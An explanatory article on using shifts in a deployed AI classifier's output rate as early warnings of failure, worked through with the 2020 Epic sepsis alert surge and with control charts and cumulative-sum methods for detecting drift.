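# Sudden shifts in AI output rates as early warnings of deployment failure

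## What an output rate is and what makes it move

Many AI systems sort cases into those that need attention and those that do not. A hospital model raises an alert when a patient's estimated risk of sepsis passes a threshold, a bank's model flags some card payments as suspected fraud, and a filter in front of a chatbot blocks some requests. The output rate of such a system is the share of cases in a period for which it gives a particular output. If a model raises alerts on 650 of the 10,000 patients seen in a week, its output rate is 6.5% and its output count is 650. The count alone can mislead, because a hospital that admits twice as many patients of the same kind will get twice as many alerts at the same rate.

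A sudden change in the output rate may be the first visible sign that a deployed system has failed, or it may mean that the system works and more people have fallen ill. Simple arithmetic explains why these two situations can look identical from the outside, and why operators watch the rate anyway.

### Why operators watch the rate

The direct way to check a system is to compare its outputs with labels, the confirmed truth about each case, such as a cardholder's confirmation that a payment was fraudulent. Labels tend to come late. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the delay in a working fraud detection system. Investigators had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Blocking the large majority took a week to ten days, and some frauds were discovered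 only when cardholders reported them weeks later. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) reports that labels in medicine can take months or years, and calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period".

Some labels never arrive. Prati and de Faria (2026) point out in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that a lender learns whether an applicant would have repaid only if it grants the loan, so it can't check whether its model was right to reject someone. Labels "arrive late, never, or are removed by corrective action", according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 sources by Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026). An example of corrective action is a doctor treating a flagged patient in time, which may prevent the event that would have proved the flag correct.

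*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how waiting for labels delays detection. It simulates a classifier that handles 300 cases a day and slowly gets worse, with the share of its flags that are right falling from 78% to below 70%. A detector with instant access to labels fires soon after the decline begins, and one that gets its labels a week late lags by several simulation steps. With delays realistic for mental-health outcomes, the detector doesn't fire before the simulation ends. Monitors that needed no labels did no better in this simulation, which is a reason not to expect too much of them.

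Outputs, by contrast, are recorded as soon as the system produces them, which is their main appeal. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) formally defines the two kinds of monitoring. With labels, an operator compares the model's recent performance with its performance on validation data. Without them, the operator compares the recent distribution of outputs with an earlier one. For a system that answers yes or no, the output rate fully describes that distribution. Naveed's team found that changes in model outputs are among the properties operators monitor most often. The US FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on AI-enabled medical devices likewise gives "detecting changes in input and output" as an example of how to manage declining performance.

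Naveed and colleagues also caution that a change in outputs does not by itself show that performance has worsened.

### The output-rate identity

Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 patients really have the condition the model looks for, and that the model's 650 alerts fall as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Does not have it | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
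| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Four quantities describe this table:

- Prevalence is the true share of cases that have the condition: 200 of 10,000, or 2%.
- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags: 160 of 200, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of cases without the condition that the system flags anyway: 490 of 9,800, or 5%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 160 of 650, or about 25%.

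On the day itself the hospital knows only the bottom row. The two rows above it need labels.

Every flag falls either on someone who has the condition or on someone who does not. The first group of flags, as a share of all cases, is the prevalence times the sensitivity. The second is the share of people without the condition times the false positive rate. Adding them gives

output rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

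With the numbers above, the output rate is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.016 + 0.049 = 0.065, or 6.5%. The positive predictive value is the first term divided by the total, 0.016 / 0.065. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, derive the same equation from the law of total probability. The equation requires no assumption about how the model works or what has changed.

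For a rare condition, the output rate is a much better gauge of false alarms than of missed cases. At these values, one extra percentage point of false positive rate adds 0.98 points to the output rate, one extra point of prevalence adds 0.75 (the gap between sensitivity and false positive rate), and one extra point of sensitivity adds only 0.02. If the model missed all 200 sick patients but still raised its usual false alarms, the output rate would drop only from 6.5% to 4.9%, and staff would still receive about three quarters of their normal alerts.

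### What a doubled rate can mean

Now let the output rate double to 13%. The identity is one equation with three unknowns, so many combinations fit.

If only the prevalence changed, then 0.13 = 0.05 + 0.75 × prevalence, which gives a prevalence of about 10.7%. If only the false positive rate changed, then 0.13 = 0.016 + 0.98 × false positive rate, which gives a false positive rate of about 11.6%. A change in sensitivity alone cannot produce the doubling, because a model that caught every true case would have an output rate of only 6.9%.

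| Per 10,000 patients | Usual week | Prevalence rises | False positive rate rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 1,067 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 853 | 160 |
| False flags | 490 | 447 | 1,140 |
| All flags | 650 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 66% | 12% |
| Missed cases | 40 | 213 | 40 |

The hospital's dashboard shows 13% in both the middle and last columns. In the middle column, an outbreak has made the alerts far more trustworthy than usual. Two in three are right, and switching the system off would be a serious mistake. In the last column, something has broken and about seven in eight alerts are false, so nurses who respond to each one lose time they need for other patients.

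The positive predictive value on its own is therefore weak evidence of whether a model is working properly. It rose from 25% to 66% in the outbreak although the model behaved exactly as before. Prati and de Faria make this point about several standard performance measures, including accuracy. These measures change with prevalence, while sensitivity and the false positive rate need not, so an alarm based on one of them can go off when the model is working properly.

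In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a clinic that trains a pneumonia model in August, when 0.1% of patients in its data have pneumonia. For months the model flags about 0.1% of X-rays, but in January it flags 5%. The model hasn't changed, so the X-rays it receives must have changed. They note that the clinic can't tell whether the model is still accurate, or how many patients have pneumonia, without some assumption about what has stayed the same.

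### Kinds of drift

The possible assumptions correspond to different kinds of drift. Drift is a change over time in the cases a system receives, or in how the features of those cases relate to the correct answer. Features are the data the system takes in about a case, such as an X-ray or a set of blood values.

Label shift is a change in prevalence in which true cases and non-cases each look the same as before. There is more pneumonia in January, but a lung with pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August. Lipton and colleagues prove that sensitivity and the false positive rate then stay fixed. The model responds only to features, so if the features of sick patients have the same distribution as before, a fixed model will flag the same share of them, and likewise for healthy patients. Under label shift, then, only prevalence can change the output rate, so one can work backwards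 from the rate to the prevalence. This inference depends on the label shift assumption, which González and colleagues call "difficult to fulfil or verify" in practice. They also stress that many changes in prevalence are not label shift. If a hospital starts taking in older patients, for example, it may see more of a disease and also see it in a different form.

Under covariate shift, the mix of features changes, but the chance that a case with given features has the condition stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a hospital that trains a model on elderly patients and then uses it on younger ones. Prevalence, sensitivity and the false positive rate can then all change together. Prevalence may also stay the same. González and colleagues mention a partly damaged sensor, which alters the measurements but not how many cases have the condition.

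Concept drift, the third kind, is a change in the relation between the features and the truth. New clinical guidelines, for example, may widen the definition of a disease. If the features stay the same, the output rate does not change, because a fixed model that receives the same kinds of patients gives the same outputs. If 400 of the 10,000 patients have the condition under the wider definition, and the model was already flagging 200 of them, its sensitivity drops from 80% to 50% while its output rate stays at 6.5%.

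Solozobov found this limit in an experiment on about 590,000 card transactions with deliberately injected drift. A combination of label-free indicators detected covariate shift and mixtures of several kinds of drift every time, but it missed concept drift whenever the features stayed the same. Real drift is messier than injected drift, so the perfect detection rate warrants some caution. The miss would recur on any dataset, because label-free indicators have nothing to detect when the features don't change.

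*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) shows that an operator cannot tell label shift from covariate shift using the new features alone, even with perfect knowledge of those features and of the old data, labels included. This is because the same features can be paired with different labels. The ambiguity in the doubling example would therefore remain even if the operator logged all the features instead of just the rate. Resolving it takes either some labels from the new period or outside information, such as a laboratory's count of confirmed infections or a record of last night's software update.

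### Five causes of a shift

Operators who see the rate jump want to know what happened and whom to call. The jump has five main possible causes, which affect the identity in different ways.

An output rate may shift because the patient population has changed. If new patients resemble the cases the model was built to detect without having the condition, the false positive rate rises. The surge in hospital sepsis alerts during the first months of COVID-19 in 2020 raised this possibility.

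An output rate may move because of a fault in data or software. A field goes missing and the system fills in a default value, or an engineer loads the wrong version of the model. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) calls the result "unnatural" drift, to distinguish it from "natural" drift that comes from users and markets. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a less dramatic case at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health care provider that uses a model to predict which patients risk going to hospital. In March 2023 a laboratory switched to a different test kit, and the values of one blood marker drifted away from those in the training data over the next 18 months. Clalit caught the drift by monitoring the model's inputs. The output rate would have been a weak detector here because the marker had little effect on the model's predictions. If the model had relied on it more,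 the drift could have changed them.

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the data that later determine its outputs. A video service that recommends more of one kind of clip will collect more clicks on that kind, and if it then trains on those clicks, it may recommend still more. The rate at which it recommends them can rise substantially without any outside event.

The output rate may move because someone is attacking the system. An attacker can flood it with inputs designed to set off alerts, or can learn to avoid setting them off. Solozobov notes that fraudsters adapt their methods while keeping their payments statistically similar to legitimate ones. That lowers sensitivity, but sensitivity barely affects the output rate when fraud is rare, so successful evasion may hardly change the rate.

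Finally, the prevalence may actually have risen, in which case a working system should produce a higher rate. Several causes can also occur at once. An epidemic increases the number of sick people and changes who they are, and a hurried software change may follow in the same week.

To call any of these a shift, an operator needs a baseline, the output rate expected if nothing has gone wrong. Choosing one is hard. At workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2025, participants asked how to establish baselines and how much deviation to allow before someone steps in. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists both as open gaps. A hospital that holds its baseline at 6.5% all year will get an alarm every flu season. If it lets the baseline follow the recent rate instead, the alarm will stop after a few weeks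 at 13%, whether the cause was an outbreak or a broken model.

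## When the patients change: the sepsis alert surge of 2020

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment can save lives, so hundreds of US hospitals run the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health records company Epic Systems. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital. In the spring of 2020, the share of patients setting off alerts more than doubled within a few weeks. COVID-19 had plainly changed who was in the hospital, but it is much harder to establish whether the model had also become less accurate.

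### The alerts week by week

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from November 2019 to April 2020 in four health systems: the University of Michigan, NYU Langone in New York, Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and BJC HealthCare in St Louis. They used an alert threshold of 6 and allowed at most one alert per patient per day, so dividing the day's alerts by the number of patients in hospital gives a daily output rate. The virus reached the systems at different times, so the researchers aligned the data by the week of the first COVID-19 case, which is week 0 below.

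| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Output rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 10,302 | 881 | 8.6% |
| −7 | 10,105 | 863 | 8.5% |
| −6 | 10,183 | 899 | 8.8% |
| −5 | 10,364 | 936 | 9.0% |
| −4 | 10,245 | 983 | 9.6% |
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| −2 | 10,001 | 956 | 9.6% |
| −1 | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
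| 4 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

For eight weeks the rate hardly moved. Wong and colleagues then compare week −3 with week 3. Pooled across hospitals, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%, and the output rate rose from 9% to 21%. The share of patients triggering alerts generally rose at larger hospitals after the virus arrived, but it rose at some smaller hospitals and fell at others.

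### Patients leaving and alerts arriving

An output rate can rise because there are more alerts or because there are fewer patients. Both happened in 2020. Hospitals cancelled elective surgery to make room for COVID-19 patients, so they lost many patients who were in fairly good health and seldom set off alerts.

The next table shows how much the departures could explain. It compares the actual rate with what the rate would have been if only non-alerting patients had left and alerts had stayed at the week 0 level of 921 a day.

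| Week | Rate if alerts had stayed at 921 | Actual rate | Alerts per day above 921 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 10.6% | −10 |
| 2 | 13.4% | 15.2% | 121 |
| 3 | 13.9% | 20.5% | 442 |
| 4 | 14.2% | 22.8% | 557 |
| 5 | 14.1% | 23.0% | 583 |

In week 1, patient departures can account for the whole increase in the alert rate. The rate was higher than in any of the previous eight weeks, even though the hospitals had slightly fewer alerts than the week before. An operator watching only the rate might have suspected the model, but the most likely cause was a change in the surgical schedule.

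By week 3, the alert rate was well above the 13.9% that departures alone would have produced, and about 440 daily alerts need another explanation. That is a minimum, because sending patients home can't add alerts. If the departing patients had alerted as often as everyone else, the 6,634 who remained would have produced only about 620 alerts a day, leaving some 740 to explain. Between weeks 2 and 5, the number of patients fell by just 5%, while daily alerts rose by 44%.

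### Where the extra alerts came from

The simplest explanation is that the new patients were sicker. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research in which more than a quarter of the patients hospitalized in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Patients without COVID-19 may have been sicker too, because people with milder complaints stayed away. At other hospitals, the average chronic illness score among non-COVID medical admissions rose from 5.3 before the pandemic to 7.1 during it, according to *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on emergency department attendances*. COVID-19 patients in the first wave scored about the same, at 6.8. This supports the idea that hospital patients were sicker, but chronic illness only indirectly indicates who will set off a sepsis alert on a given day.

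Many of the sicker patients may in fact have had sepsis, since the medical definition includes sepsis caused by viruses. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, searched the records of five Massachusetts hospitals belonging to Mass General Brigham, one of the four systems in the alert study. They counted a patient as having COVID-19 sepsis if the patient had the virus and signs of organ failure, such as needing a ventilator or high levels of oxygen. Physicians who reviewed a random sample of 200 COVID-19 admissions confirmed about 83% of the sepsis cases this rule had identified.

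From March to May 2020, the five hospitals had 29,615 admissions. Shappell and colleagues found COVID-19 sepsis in 1,469 of them (5.0%) and presumed bacterial sepsis in another 2,204 (7.4%). The virus therefore raised the number of sepsis cases by about two thirds over the presumed bacterial cases alone.

Even that understates the effect on daily alerts, because patients with sepsis stay longer. Over the whole study, the median stay was 10 days for COVID-19 sepsis, 9 for bacterial sepsis and 3 for everyone else. If each group had stayed for exactly its median time, patients with COVID-19 sepsis would have filled about 13% of beds on a typical day that spring. A model that flagged half of them each day would roughly account for the 442 unexplained alerts in week 3, which amount to 6.7% of patients in hospital. The estimate is crude, because medians are poor substitutes for averages and Massachusetts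 may not represent the other three systems, but it shows that real sepsis was common enough to explain much of the surge. It doesn't show that these patients triggered the alerts, which Shappell and colleagues did not examine.

The model may also have mistaken COVID-19 for sepsis in patients who had only COVID-19. Over the 33 months of the Massachusetts study, 72% of COVID-19 admissions did not meet the criteria for sepsis, although the share was probably lower in the first wave, before vaccines. The original Epic model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so if doctors prescribed them to COVID-19 patients as a precaution, the prescriptions could have raised scores and triggered false alerts.

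Later research offers some indirect support for misreading. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an analysis of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions at once, perhaps because sepsis is hard to tell apart from other serious illness. Because the analysis compares hospitals with one another, it does not establish that the model got worse at any one hospital in April 2020.

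Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so these explanations remain open. Even with full patient records, choosing between them would require deciding what the alert was for. A COVID-19 patient with failing organs and no bacterial infection is a true case if the hospital wants to find all sepsis, but a false alarm if it wants to find people who need antibiotics. The surge is largely a rise in prevalence under the first definition and largely a rise in the false positive rate under the second. Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infection, so even accurate alerts could have prompted the wrong response.

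### How good the model was before COVID-19

Some of the suspicion about the 2020 alerts comes from a separate study of pre-pandemic data. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Its main measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The Epic model's AUC was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

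At the threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%. That is higher than the 9% in the weekly table because a patient who stays several days has several chances to set off an alert. The model caught 843 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis and missed 1,709, for a sensitivity of 33%. The other 6,128 hospitalizations with alerts did not involve sepsis, so the positive predictive value was 12% and the false positive rate was about 17%.

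Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap mainly to definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted. An alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics is of little use, though it may be correct. Epic responded, in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false positives.

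A steady output rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model works well. The rate in the 24 hospitals stayed near 9% for eight weeks, yet at Michigan, only months earlier, about seven in eight alerts had been false. Because most alerts were already false, a large number of false alerts in April 2020 would not prove that COVID-19 had broken the model.

The Michigan figures suggest that a rise in prevalence could not have produced the surge by itself. If only prevalence had changed, as label shift assumes, sensitivity would have stayed at 33% and the false positive rate at 17%. Even if every patient had sepsis, the model would have flagged only 33% of hospitalizations, less than twice the usual 18%, but the daily alert rate in the 24 hospitals more than doubled. This comparison is rough because one rate is per hospitalization and the other is per day, and because the daily counts may include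 alerts on patients whom doctors were already treating. The departure of elective patients could explain why more than prevalence changed. They were probably the patients without sepsis who were least likely to set off alerts, so the false positive rate would rise among those who remained, even if the model scored each individual exactly as before.

### Whether this was dataset shift

The episode became a standard example of AI failure through a 2021 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues. They define dataset shift as a mismatch between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use, which makes the system underperform. They attribute it to changes in technology, such as a new records system that redefines a variable; changes in population and setting, such as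 a merger that brings in rural patients; and changes in behavior, such as a measurable rise in documented sepsis diagnoses caused by payment rules that favored the diagnosis.

Finlayson and colleagues attribute Michigan's alerts to such a shift. They describe the alerting as "spurious" and write that the pandemic had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". This is plausible, because a feverish, breathless patient in an American hospital might well have had a bacterial infection before 2020, but in April 2020 the same symptoms often meant COVID-19. However, the letter gives no accuracy figures for the period. Wong and colleagues, whose paper came out four months later and shares an author with the letter, write more cautiously that the increase "could have resulted from dataset shift".

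The letter's account combines two kinds of drift. The arrival of many feverish patients is a change in the mix of features, which can raise the output rate. A change in what a fever means is concept drift, which does not by itself change the rate. The weekly counts are therefore strong evidence that the patients changed, but almost no evidence about whether the model's judgments became worse. Under Finlayson and colleagues' own definition, dataset shift occurs only if the judgments became worse.

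### How Michigan noticed

Karandeep Singh told Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, that nurses had reported a rise in alerts to levels that "felt untenable". Singh headed the Michigan committee responsible for clinical AI and is an author of both papers. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization. Finlayson and colleagues use the word "decommission", but the alerts later returned. The researchers later counted the alerts across the 24 hospitals, largely because of the nurses' reports.

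Someone watching the output rate might have asked questions sooner. In the pooled data, the rate had reached 15.2% by week 2, far above its earlier range. Whether the smaller rise in week 1 would have set off an alarm depends on the operator's control limits. The output count would have given a later signal, since it did not rise in week 1. However, Michigan's own weekly figures would have been noisier than the total for 24 hospitals, and in March 2020 nobody could align the data to the epidemic's arrival because it was still arriving.

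The nurses could see the patients, so they had information that alert counts don't contain. But they complained about the number of alerts, which can be a problem even when the alerts are right. Staff had to respond to about 1.4 times as many alerts as before while caring for sicker patients. Singh argues for pausing partly because even a well-resourced hospital can respond to only so many alerts. The pause may have been sensible even if the model was as accurate as before, so it isn't evidence that the model had become less accurate.

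### The current model

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it performed better than the original at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% (at Michigan) and 26% of its alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the original in August 2025.

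The choice of sepsis definition still matters a great deal. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version at Mass General Brigham without showing its scores to clinicians. In the same 198,494 encounters, the prevalence of sepsis was 1.2%, 2.0% or 2.9% depending on which of three standard definitions they applied, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. They also checked performance weekly for almost six months and detected no drift.

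Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston and found worse results. When they judged each patient by their highest score, the AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were right. Judging every prediction separately, which is closer to what staff experience, lowered the AUC to 0.62 and the share of correct alerts to about 4%.

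Their data also show that 13.6% of predictions reached the alert threshold in the first two hours of a stay, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later on. A hospital that suddenly admits many new patients could therefore see its output rate jump even if the newcomers are no sicker than usual. All three evaluations used data from between August 2023 and March 2025, so they do not show how the new version would behave in a shock like that of spring 2020.

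## Detecting a shift: control charts, cumulative sums and score distributions

The nurses at Michigan noticed the extra sepsis alerts because they had to answer them. An operator who sees only the numbers needs a rule for deciding when a rate has changed more than chance would explain. Walter Shewhart introduced such a rule, the control chart, in manufacturing about a century ago, and hospitals later adopted it to watch for rises in complications and deaths. It is easy to apply to AI outputs because an alert, like a complication, either happens or doesn't.

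### A control chart for a rate

A control chart plots the rate for each period, with a line at the baseline and a limit on either side. If p is the baseline and n is the number of cases in the period, the limits for a proportion are

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard deviation of the rate, roughly how far it typically differs from p by chance. For a hospital that sees 10,000 patients a week and usually flags 6.5% of them, the standard deviation is 0.25 percentage points, so the limits are 5.8% and 7.2%. A week at 13% is far outside them. For a clinic with 100 patients a week, the limits are ten times as far from the baseline. The upper limit is 13.9%, so a week at 13% raises no alarm. The lower limit is below zero, so the chart can never signal a fall.

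The three-standard-deviation limit is a convention. According to JMP, a maker of statistics software, this kind of chart gives a false alarm once every 370 points on average. That is about every seven years if the operator plots a point weekly, or every two weeks if the operator plots one hourly.

Control limits have to change with the sample size, n. *The I′-chart* (Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed, 2026) illustrates this with data from a children's diabetes clinic in Denmark. In April 2020, the first month of lockdown, the children's average blood sugar measure rose above the upper limit on a chart that used the same limits for every month. Far fewer children had come in that month, so the average was less precise. When the limits took the number of patients into account, the point fell inside them.

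### Why real rates vary more than the formula allows

The formula holds only if every case is equally likely to set off an alert and cases are independent. Hospital patients meet neither condition. Someone who stays for a week may set off an alert every day, infections spread between people, and the mix of patients changes with the surgical schedule. The real variance of a rate is therefore closer to p(1 − p)/n plus an amount that doesn't depend on n. When n is large, the first term nearly vanishes but the second remains, so the formula's limits are far too narrow.

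The weekly sepsis figures from the 24 hospitals show how large the error can be. Over the nine weeks ending with the week of the first COVID-19 case, an average of 9.1% of patients set off an alert each day. About 10,000 patients were in hospital on any day, so each weekly figure covers about 71,000 patient-days. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points and limits of about 8.75% and 9.39%. Four of the nine weeks fall outside those limits, although the epidemic had barely begun. The actual standard deviation from week to week was 0.42 points, about four times what the formula predicts.

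One remedy is to use the standard deviation of the past rates themselves. Another is a correction by the statistician Laney. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* explains the method. The operator uses the formula's standard deviation to calculate how many standard deviations each past rate is above or below the baseline. The operator then averages the absolute changes from one point to the next and divides by 1.128, which converts an average change into a standard deviation. The result is the factor by which to widen the limits, about 2.9 for the sepsis weeks.

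The problem is common in hospital data. *Closing the Fluid Gap*, a project on intravenous fluid orders in a network of community hospitals, found significantly more variation at every site than the formula allows, and switched to Laney's chart to avoid false alarms.

Even when the formula is right, large samples make trivial changes detectable. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose customers go from 50% male to 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers, a standard test rejects chance as the explanation, and a control chart would also raise an alarm because the change is 3.2 standard deviations, yet no one would rebuild a credit model over a change that small. Two members of the team had earlier proposed comparing the largest relative change with a tolerance that the bank sets in advance,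 using a lower tolerance where an inaccurate model could lose more money.

### The sepsis weeks on a chart

The limits based on the actual week-to-week variation are 7.8% and 10.3% for the share of patients with an alert. The same method gives an average of 921 alerts a day, with an upper limit of 1,039.

| Week | Share alerting | Above 10.3%? | Alerts per day | Above 1,039? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
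| 0 | 9.4% | No | 921 | No |
| 1 | 10.6% | Yes | 911 | No |
| 2 | 15.2% | Yes | 1,042 | Yes |
| 3 | 20.5% | Yes | 1,363 | Yes |

An operator watching the share would have had an alarm in week 1. Watching the count as well would have given the operator a good clue about where to look, because a share that rises while the count stays flat points to a drop in the number of patients.

An operator watching only the count would have seen nothing unusual until week 2, when the count passed the limit by three alerts a day. That alarm depended on the choice of baseline. If the baseline had started one week later, the limit would have been 1,043 and the count would have stayed below it that week. The count gave its first unmistakable signal in week 3. But the count is closer to what nurses experience, so its alarm is the better sign that staff are getting overloaded.

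The week 1 alarm is less certain than it appears in the table, because the baseline has only nine data points. Anhøj's team warns that limits based on fewer than about 20 to 25 are unreliable. The true standard deviation here could plausibly be from 0.28 to 0.80 percentage points. If it were 0.80, the limit for the share would be 11.5%, and the alarm would come in week 2 instead.

Counts are also essential when no cases reach the model, because the output rate is then undefined. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms, partly with control charts. For two of them, weekly runs fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the text label on a type of MRI scan, and the software that forwards scans to the algorithm no longer recognized it. In the other, infrastructure changes had cut the algorithm off. A third chart showed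 a sudden peak in how often radiologists accepted or rejected one algorithm's results. The peak came from a single new user who was clicking on the wrong algorithm.

### Cumulative sums

A control chart tests each point separately, so it's slow to detect a small change that lasts. A rate that settles one standard deviation above its baseline may stay inside the limits for months. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which Page introduced in 1954, instead adds up successive points' deviations from the baseline.

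Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, give the version for yes-or-no events. The operator chooses the usual rate, c₀, and the smallest rate worth detecting, c₁. After each case, the chart moves by a weight W:

- W = log(c₁/c₀) if the system gives the output
- W = log((1 − c₁)/(1 − c₀)) if it does not

Each weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is at the changed rate than at the usual one. The new value of the sum C is

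C = max(0, previous C + W)

and the chart signals when C passes a limit h.

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a doubling from 6.5% to 13%. Each alert then adds 0.693 to the sum, and each patient without an alert subtracts 0.072. At the usual rate the sum loses an average of 0.022 per patient, so it stays near zero. At 13% it gains an average of 0.027 per patient. Gains and losses balance at a rate of about 9.4%, so a rate that drifts from 6.5% to 7.5% and back causes little accumulation. A CUSUM tuned to a large change is therefore somewhat less likely to be set off by the ordinary variation that triggers a control chart with overly narrow limits.

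The reset at zero keeps quiet periods from delaying the detection of a later rise. Without it, 1,000 patients at the usual rate would lower the sum to about −22, and the rate would then have to stay doubled for about 800 patients to bring it back to zero. To detect falls as well, the operator runs a second CUSUM with c₁ below c₀.

A simpler version works on daily or weekly figures. Each period, the chart subtracts the baseline and an allowance from the new value and adds the result to a running total, which resets to zero if it turns negative. The allowance is often half a standard deviation, and the chart signals a shift when the total passes a limit, commonly four standard deviations. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), a study led by FDA researchers, used this method to detect when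 the wrong kinds of images enter a stream of X-rays or CT scans.

According to JMP's figures, this CUSUM with a limit of five takes 38 points on average to detect a lasting shift of half a standard deviation, while an ordinary control chart takes 155. The CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms, one every 465 points compared with one every 370 for the control chart.

An ordinary control chart can detect a sudden large jump sooner than a CUSUM. With the common settings, a CUSUM of the weekly share of patients with sepsis alerts reaches 3.8 standard deviations in week 1, just short of the limit of four, and signals in week 2. A CUSUM of the number of alerts signals in week 3. Both signals come a week later than on the ordinary chart, because the CUSUM subtracts an allowance from each new value and has a higher limit. An operator worried about both sudden and slow failures has good reason to run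 both charts.

Weekly points also delay any chart, because each point is available only once the week is over. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) gives this delay as a reason to update after every case when monitoring surgeons. Updating after every output is easy when an AI system logs each one as it is produced.

### Choosing the limit

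A higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives two bounds for a CUSUM of log-likelihood ratios with limit h. The average time to a false alarm is at least e^h, so it grows exponentially with the limit, while the bound on the average detection delay grows only linearly. The trade-off therefore appears favorable at first. For the hospital looking for a doubling from 6.5%, the bounds are as follows.

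| Limit h | Patients until a false alarm, on average | Patients until detection, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | At least 1,100 | At most 340 |
| 14 | At least 1.2 million | At most 590 |

With 10,000 patients a week, a limit of 14 would give a false alarm less than once in two years and still detect a doubling of the usual rate within half a day. These figures assume that patients are independent and that the usual rate is constant. In real hospitals, false alarms would be more frequent and detection would be slower.

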